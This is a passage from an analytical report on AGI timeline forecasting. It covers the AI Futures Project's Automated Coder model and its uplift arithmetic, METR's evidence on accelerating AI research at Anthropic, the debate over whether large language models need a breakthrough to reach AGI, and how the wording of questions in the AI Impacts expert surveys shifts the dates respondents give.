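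By August the group had concluded that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds coding uplift and revenue as alternative measures. The forecasters run the model with each measure and combine the results, giving uplift the most weight.

### The simple version

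The August update also includes a calculation that anyone can do by hand. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is the excess over 1. If *U* is the present uplift and *D* the doubling time of the excess, the wait for an Automated Coder is

$$t = D \times \log_2\frac{U_{\text{needed}}-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The other rows change one or two inputs, and their dates are this report's own calculations.

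| Present uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 100x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
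| 1.04x | 3.5 months | 20x | 31 months | March 2029 |

Even a required uplift of 100x delays the date by only a year. The method's main attraction is that people who disagree about what counts as an Automated Coder still get similar dates. The present uplift matters more when it is close to 1x, since the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x is more than two doublings.

The dates in the table all fall within three years of each other only because every row assumes fast exponential growth. If the excess doubled every 18 months, Kokotajlo's other inputs would give late 2032 (calculated here). The evidence for the doubling time therefore matters most in judging the forecast.

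### Adjustments by judgement

All three forecasters depart from the model's date. Kokotajlo changed it least, moving it one month earlier because the world seemed to be progressing at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

Lifland moves the date later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. For the same reasons, he had moved the date from the group's previous model, which was for a slightly stronger milestone, from December 2028 to 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

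Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. One of his reasons was that AI's honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit how useful it is.

Halstead's adjusted figures imply a hazard of about 93% per decade until January 2030, 75% per decade from then until 2035, and 37% per decade from 2035 to 2050 (calculated here). His 80% probability by 2035 would therefore be a poor guide to the chance in the following decade.

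### The surprise in November

Three months after the August update, METR's findings at Anthropic provided an unplanned test of the model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other evidence, METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

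Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had caused a speed-up of about 1.7x. In August, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Other well-informed people were surprised too. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates Kokotajlo had used, expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

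The cause of the speed-up is still disputed. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that most of its reasoning for that figure is redacted. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

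Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Discarding simulations that disagree with new evidence is sound if the model is basically right. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model's structure may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reason. Most of the matching simulations assume that AI already had good research taste (skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results) in September 2026, typically as good as a median human researcher's. The group looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

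METR's update of 20 November is a reason to be cautious about that assumption. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR used publicly available models, and Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger. Halstead also mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

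### Self-reported speed-ups

Most of the evidence on coding uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months in deference to colleagues. But the surveys are hard to compare, because the 1.25x was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey about a different model.

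METR's own study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

The group accepts that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but replies, correctly, that a constant exaggeration does not affect the growth rate. It would still change the forecast date: if the staff overstate the excess fourfold, the Automated Coder comes two doublings later, which is ten months at Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time (calculated here).

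The exaggeration doesn't seem to be constant. By autumn, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. If the present uplift is 12x, the simple version would put the Automated Coder only four months away (calculated here). But the company's measured progress had roughly doubled in speed. Some of the gap between reported productivity and measured progress is expected, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to put survey answers straight into the formula.

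OpenAI has published a more direct measurement. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that level of reliability, the horizon at least doubled in seven months (calculated here). On METR's recent trend it would have grown 3.4-fold, and the published figures are too coarse to rule that out.

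### Benchmarks and useful work

METR's tasks have answers that a computer can grade. METR acknowledges that they also never require working with other agents and rarely penalise a mistake severely. These differences from ordinary work probably favour AI. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that because of these weaknesses and a small, biased sample of human testers, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

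Naam tries to measure the difference. At 80% reliability, he estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

If a gap of that size stays constant, it only delays the predicted date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at METR's recent pace (calculated here). A more serious problem is that, by Naam's estimate, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the doubling time is wrong as well as the starting point.

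Both trends may be real. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. On that view, a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing the kind of task and the success rate. OpenAI's agents were similarly uneven, succeeding in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models.

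All of the current measures have drawbacks. The time horizon is fairly easy to measure, but the tasks used to measure it are far from everyday work. Coding uplift is closer to that work, but most of the data on it is self-reported. Revenue is objective, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year, but the AI Futures Project assumes that the leading company's revenue is currently growing five to sevenfold a year because it expects a slowdown soon.

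### Parameters and prior opinions

Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, even though he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. This made him slightly more confident, but the agreement is weak evidence because he made all the guesses himself and all three versions use the same forecast of effective compute, so an error in that forecast would make all three dates wrong.

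The group admits that it may have been "subconsciously biased" towards parameters that confirmed its members' existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had already seen the simple version's output when he set his own uplift parameters. Sceptics can also hold a view before they choose their numbers, and mistakes have gone in both directions. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that even his own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 had been too slow.

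In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland defends using a flawed model on practical grounds. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to guess when AGI will arrive, and an explicit guess is easier to examine than an unstated one. This is a good argument for publishing a model, but it doesn't show that the model's dates are more accurate than informed intuition. The model's most useful feature may be that readers can enter their own numbers on the group's website and see which disagreements change the date.

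### From automated coding to AGI

An Automated Coder could write all of an AI company's software and still be unable to choose what to research next, run a hospital or negotiate a contract. The AI Futures Model therefore has two further steps between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, its nearest equivalent to AGI. AI must first take over the rest of AI research, and that research must then produce systems that match top experts in nearly every other field.

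The length of these steps depends mostly on how quickly AI gains research taste as it improves. In April, Kokotajlo put this parameter at 3.0 and Lifland put it at 2.1. Using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Until August, the model also left out the time needed to train a new AI after someone discovers a better method, which made very fast progress look too likely. Halstead suspects that other similar delays are still missing, so he gives a 25% chance that the step to TED-AI takes at least six months, however short the model's estimate is.

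The delay between the Automated Coder and AGI is also likely to be shorter if the Automated Coder arrives early. If automating coding takes little extra computing power and few new algorithms, the later steps probably will too. Adding the same number of years to every possible date for the Automated Coder would miss this.

A reader can account for the further steps to AGI by multiplying by one more probability. Someone who accepts Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI would follow within three years, should give AGI at least a 42% chance by January 2033 (calculated here). The figure is a minimum because an Automated Coder could also arrive after January 2030 and still lead to AGI by January 2033. The 70% has to allow for the chance that AI research runs into a problem that faster coding cannot solve. Under a definition such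 as HLMI, AGI also requires robots that can do physical work more cheaply than people, so the 70% has to account for that progress too, which none of the measures in this model tracks.

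## Allowing for a breakthrough that has not yet been made

A trend model gives a date for AGI only if the trend leads to AGI. Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and then improve with reinforcement learning. Some researchers think that no LLM will become AGI, however large. If they are right, AGI needs a breakthrough, meaning a new idea or method, not just steady improvement of the known ones.

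### Two routes to AGI

A forecaster can allow for this with three probabilities. Let *s* be the chance that known methods suffice, and *a* the chance that they deliver AGI within the decade if they do. Let *b* be the chance that, if they don't, somebody both finds a new approach and develops it into AGI within the decade. Then

$$P = s \cdot a + (1-s) \cdot b$$

Trend models help to estimate *a*. If *a* is 0.7, the chance of AGI within the decade is as follows (calculated here):

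| Chance that known methods suffice | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 34% |

Someone who is certain that LLMs will fail should still give AGI a probability of *b*, not zero. The higher *b* is, the less the argument about LLMs matters.

Some published trend forecasts already allow for the chance that the trend fails, so multiplying them by *s* would count that chance twice. The formula also leaves out cases where known methods would eventually produce AGI but a new approach produces it first. Including them would add at most about 4 percentage points to the table's top row (calculated here).

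### Why language models might fall short

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, considers LLMs a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He left Meta to build an alternative. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which would learn physical laws and cause and effect so that they could predict the results of actions. In October 2026 he said that LLMs excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most of the real world is much less predictable (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours.

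LeCun also argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report from 30 November 2026. He bases this on the amount of data involved. A typical LLM trains on at least 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of text about a word long. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has also taken in about 100 terabytes through the optic nerves, at roughly two megabytes a second.

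This comparison is weak evidence about current methods. People born blind receive none of that visual data and still develop human-level intelligence. Developers also already train LLMs on images and by trial and error, as well as on text. The point about robots is stronger, but how much it matters depends on the definition of AGI. Someone forecasting LEAP's AGI or TED-AI, which exclude physical work, could agree with LeCun about robots and still think known methods will probably be enough.

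Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, also thinks LLMs will never become AGI, but he expects AGI to arrive much more suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the brain's learning algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome, yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple algorithm that no one has discovered yet. In his view, LLMs make up for lacking it with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. He expects that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

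#### Learning after training

Much of the disagreement concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines an LLM that was trained on data containing no linear algebra and is then given a pile of textbooks on the subject. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, no longer change, so each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of the books afresh in one pass through a fixed number of layers. But a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks one pass has too few steps to build such a chain of new concepts. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the notes would be just as unintelligible on the next pass. A human student could learn the subject in weeks or months because her brain changes as she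 reads.

Nobody has run this experiment. One commenter replied that a model could be trained to write explanations that it would understand quickly in later passes. The commenter also doubted that AI needs to learn whole new subjects this way to automate AI research, since researchers can still find many easy improvements with existing concepts. Another commenter pointed to a method from the AI company Sakana that almost instantly turns new material into a small change to an LLM's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this method as real continual learning, and he leaves open whether repeatedly retraining an LLM could achieve it.

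People who agree that the problem matters still disagree about its difficulty. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Amodei thought it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that better memory and better use of long texts should provide a useful substitute in 2026 and 2027. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether such a substitute counts as a known method or a breakthrough, and use the same answer when estimating *s* and *b*.

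### What AI's mathematical results add

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. In 2025, Byrnes had used it as an analogy, arguing that a simple theory of intelligence could remain undiscovered despite the rewards for finding it, just as a million-dollar prize had failed to produce a proof.

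Byrnes also expected LLMs to help find a new approach only in the way that ordinary research software does. That is harder to believe now that an LLM has helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the proof is a reason to raise *b* as well as *s*.

LeCun was unmoved, and asked on 22 November why a superintelligence still couldn't drive a car anywhere. People replied that self-driving cars already carry passengers, and that a 17-year-old learner has had 17 years of training. LeCun's position is at least consistent, since a month before the announcement he had named mathematics as a strength of LLMs.

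In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) and the comments on it, Byrnes said he thought earlier AI proofs mostly rearranged ideas that mathematicians already had, which is why mathematicians could understand them quickly. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go after at most 72 hours of training, without imitating human games. He still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". But he admitted he found it hard to turn this claim into predictions about what LLMs will be unable to do, which also makes the claim hard for anyone to test.

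One of his examples shows how far a model could get without new concepts. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never solve it, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve it in 36% of attempts (calculated here). People still disagree about whether AGI requires anything beyond this kind of reliability.

Patel was among those who changed their minds. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AGI in the next decade or two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics.

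Someone who started with *s* at 0.2 and thinks the proofs were twice as likely if known methods suffice as if they don't should raise *s* to 0.33. With *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.1, this change raises the chance of AGI within the decade from 22% to 30% (calculated here). LeCun would presumably say that the proofs were about equally likely either way and leave *s* unchanged.

### Finding the idea and developing it

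Suppose the missing idea has a 5% chance of turning up each year, which amounts to 40% over a decade. But if it then takes seven years to develop the idea into AGI, somebody has to find it in the first three years, and the chance of that is only 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. For a yearly chance *q* and a development time of *L* years,

$$b = 1-(1-q)^{10-L}$$

The 5% is only an illustration. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait for a breakthrough using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, appeared in 2017. Since nine years have passed without an equally important idea, the rule gives a 50% chance of one in the next nine years and a 25% chance in the next three. For an idea as important as modern deep learning,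 which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after sixteen.

These figures match Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, so the same formula also gives the chance for other periods. The table shows the chance that somebody finds the idea and finishes developing it within ten years (calculated for this report). The last column is for readers who think AGI needs an idea as basic as the multi-layer neural network, which Alexander dates to 1967.

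| Development time | 5% a year | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning | As big as multi-layer networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 53% | 38% | 14% |
| 2 years | 34% | 47% | 33% | 12% |
| 5 years | 23% | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| 7 years | 14% | 25% | 16% | 5% |

The next big idea may not be the one AGI needs, so the true chance could be well below these figures. It could also be higher. Alexander expects ideas to come faster than Lindy's law suggests because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI will increasingly help them. The right idea may already exist in a paper that hardly anyone has read, in which case only the development time matters.

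### How short the lag can be

Byrnes points out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks a new approach could develop faster, because researchers in 2018 still had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts. Alexander also counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, and says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again.

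A sceptic who debated this with Byrnes in October 2025 replied that LLMs had been in development for seven years and still weren't AGI. If they do lead to AGI, getting there takes more than seven years, and if they don't, their history can't show how long it takes to get from a new method to AGI. The sceptic also doubted that tools designed for LLMs would suit a very different method, and noted that researchers with unusual ideas struggle to get funding.

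The sceptic is right about what the example can prove. The transformer is nine years old, so even if LLMs are on the way to AGI, getting there from that idea takes at least nine years. If a new approach also took nine years to lead to AGI, a 5% chance of finding it each year would make *b* only 5%. If half of that time was spent on scaling that need not be repeated, *b* would be about 25% (both figures are this report's calculations).

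Byrnes and the sceptic were also partly measuring from different starting points. Byrnes agreed that a line of research usually takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to AGI. His estimate starts later, when the approach is about to do something LLMs can't. From there, he expects superintelligence within two years, after perhaps 30 person-years of work or less. He reasons that an AI that has to reach human understanding without imitating people will already have overcome most of the obstacles.

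A long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that AI would improve more gradually than Byrnes expects. The core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get the present results from it. Early versions of a new method would probably be inefficient, so developers would first run them on very large computers and combine them with LLMs. The reply's account seems more likely, because developers already have the computers and would have strong reason to use a promising method before it was efficient.

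In June 2025 Byrnes put AGI "probably" 5 to 25 years away. If that means an 80% chance spread evenly over those years, with 10% before and 10% after, it implies about 34% for the decade after 2026 (calculated here). This is as high as the table's estimate for someone who gives LLMs a 20% chance of success and sets *b* at 0.25. LeCun estimated in 2024 that his research plan would take at least a decade, and probably much longer, to reach human-level AI, so his *b* for the same decade should be much lower.

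### Whether a new approach would continue the trend

Alexander goes further and argues that extrapolating from LLMs may give the right date even if LLMs never reach AGI. He says past breakthroughs allowed AI to keep improving when an older method stopped benefiting from more computing power. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about, and then progress to resume where it left off, at the same rate.

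If that is right, *b* is almost as large as *a*, and it hardly matters whether LLMs suffice. But this requires a workable alternative to be ready when LLMs stall, and Alexander himself expects that companies won't risk pursuing one while LLMs are still improving, so the alternatives would be largely untested. Other fields have waited much longer for their next advance, as superconductor research did for 33 years. A forecaster who sets *b* close to *a* should therefore be able to name an alternative that already works on a small scale and improves with more computing power.

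## What surveys of AI researchers show, and how wording changes the answers

Trend models, base rates and estimates of a missing breakthrough all rely on judgement, and AI researchers are an obvious group to ask. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted nineteen surveys on the date of human-level AI. The first, from 1972, was by the British computer scientist Donald Michie, who polled others in his field. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the experts' median answers were a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

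These surveys used different definitions and sampled different kinds of people, so comparing them shows little about how opinion has changed. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times, is more useful for tracking change because its questions have stayed almost the same since 2016.

### Who answered, and what they said

Grace and her colleagues survey people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 round had 352 respondents and the 2022 round had 738, all drawn from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2023 round, they added three more conferences and a journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 authors, offered each $50 for a survey of about 16 minutes, and got 2,778 responses (15%). Each person saw only some of the questions, so 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for HLMI (machines do every task better and more cheaply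 than workers) and 774 for FAOL (machines could do the same for every occupation).

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts collected answers for a newer round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), of which it analysed 1,580.

| Answers from | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
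|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| Mid 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Not reported | 2042 | Not reported | 2098 |

If the yearly chance of arrival stays constant until it happens, the 2024 medians imply a 32% chance per decade for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 9% for full automation of labor (FAOL), up from 25% and 7% a year earlier. These percentages were calculated for this report.

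The 2023 answers are three years old and predate most of today's AI systems. The strongest model respondents could have used was GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes. The time horizon was 40 minutes for o1, which came out in the month of the 2024 round, and is an estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best models of late 2026. Quoting the survey as what researchers think now therefore means guessing how they would have reacted to two years of rapid progress. A small poll from October 2026 suggests their views could have changed a lot. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of 103 researchers said AGI already exists, though the poll used a looser definition.

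Between 2016 and mid 2022, developers invented the transformer and built GPT-3, yet the researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year. It then moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Many researchers probably hadn't thought much about the question until the public did, since only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. That seems a more likely explanation than ChatGPT being much better evidence about AGI than everything that led up to it.

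### From three answers to one curve

No respondent drew a probability curve or gave the average date that newspapers report. Each person gave three pairs of a date and a probability. Half of them named the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL the last period was 50 years. The mismatch began as a mistake in 2016, and the organisers kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

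Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data. They removed answers in which the probability fell as time passed, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. If someone wrote "2033" where the question wanted a number of years, they changed it to 10, and they replaced "never" with 100 million years. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, choosing the curve that minimises

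$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(p_i-\hat p_i\right)^2$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability the person gave for a date and *p̂ᵢ* is the curve's probability for the same date. Finally, they took the mean of all the curves' probabilities in each year. The published 50% date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, attributes this to the formula above, which treats a 5-point error near 99% as no worse than one near 50%. But going from 94% to 99% makes failure six times less likely, while going from 50% to 55% reduces it by only a tenth. He recommends either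 a formula that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily or a more flexible curve that passes through all three points.

Neither change has much effect on the combined forecast. Most of the individual fits are acceptable, and the more than 15% that are extremely poor hardly change the average. Readers who only want the group's date can therefore ignore the fitting method, though it matters for studying individual respondents.

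The method of averaging matters much more. Averaging people's dates gives useless results, because a few people answer "never" or name a very distant year. Among those asked for the year when HLMI has a 50% chance, the mean answer was 1,310 years away and the median was 20. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, since no one can give more than 100%, but differences between small probabilities barely affect the mean. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean is still about 5%, even though their answer is ten times lower.

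Averaging the odds geometrically would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use that method here because so many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes the combined probability zero. He concludes that the choice is between the mean and the median, and he is very unsure which is better.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The organisers randomly assigned respondents to name years or give probabilities, so both groups should have held the same opinions on average, but their answers were very different. The table gives the median answers from 2023, before any fitting or averaging.

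| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. After fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, or about 33% and 18% per decade (calculated here). This difference of 15 percentage points is nearly twice the rise of about 8 points in the probability per decade between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

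The effect also appears with events less vague than HLMI. The median respondent asked about the year 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could replace a retail salesperson by then. But when others were asked which year the chance would reach 50%, 85% named 2043 or earlier. The same effect appeared in every round that Grace and colleagues have analysed, and in a separate 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report that people who named years gave dates 57% sooner, but their model predicts the logarithm of the wait, so its coefficient of −0.57 means the wait was about 43% shorter (calculated here), close to the halving in 2023.

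Nobody knows why this happens. One plausible reason is that respondents take a hint from the numbers in the question. A person asked to name the year of a 90% chance must imagine that HLMI will almost certainly arrive, whereas a person asked for the chance within ten years can answer 0%. Researchers could test this by asking different groups about different sets of years, such as 5, 10 and 20 or 50, 100 and 200. If the numbers act as hints, the groups would give inconsistent curves.

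Grace and colleagues concede that they don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts. That is their only reason for giving both sets of answers equal weight in the combined 2047 date. They point out that even the later answer in 2023, 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. The shift towards earlier dates was therefore larger than the gap between the combined 2023 answer and the later one, which makes it hard to dismiss.

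### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still. In 2023 it was 69 years, and in 2024 it was 56. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations and say they don't know which is right:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
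- People answered the FAOL question after dating the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may have forecast when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

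The first explanation can account for much of the gap only if the respondents were extremely pessimistic. The average curves give FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI about 55%. If the two events differ only in the condition, and a disruption would rule out automation completely, respondents would have to think such a disruption more than 60% likely by 2051 (calculated here).

The explanation about physical work also has a problem. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Many of them evidently believed their own kind of work would outlast most manual work. They may still have pictured more physical work when they considered all occupations together, but most of them did not have robotics in mind as the main obstacle.

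Other answers in the survey support the idea that people give later dates when they think about particular cases. On average, respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, though a machine that does every task can do surgery and AI research. They also put the 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, three years later than the one for HLMI. Different people answered these questions, but the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the contradiction is in the group's opinion as well as in the averages.

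If this explanation is right, the HLMI date might be too early by the respondents' own standards, because they gave it without thinking through what "every task" includes. But another part of the survey weakly supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had moved towards human level in that time. At the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. Most respondents also said that progress had been speeding up. The support is weak because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before AI can do everything.

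### What changes in Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski thinks it is a mistake to publish two dates and let readers choose. He looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The survey's best-known result is therefore 2047, the date for HLMI, although the survey also produced a date of 2116 for FAOL.

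He treats the two questions as wordings of the same question, pools the answers with equal weight, and uses the median instead of the mean. The hazards in the table were calculated for this report and cover the periods from 2023 to the 20% date, from the 20% date to the 50% date, and from the 50% date to the 80% date.

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Hazard per decade in each period |
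|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 24%, 25%, 14% |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 8%, 8%, 1% |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 9%, 17%, 26% |

(His rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The pooled median is 2073, between the other two, but the shape of the curve changes more. The hazard on the mean curve for HLMI is highest in the first decades and then falls, while on the pooled median curve it starts at 9% and nearly triples. Someone planning for the next ten years would draw opposite conclusions from the two curves, even though they come from the same survey.

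The shape changes because a minority's answers can shift the mean without shifting the median. For example, a large majority gives FAOL almost no chance by 2040, while a minority gives it a high chance, which raises the mean but not the median. By the end of the century, opinions on FAOL form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so few respondents hold a view close to the median. The low cluster keeps the mean from reaching 80% until 2843, while the median rises quickly once the high cluster becomes the larger one.

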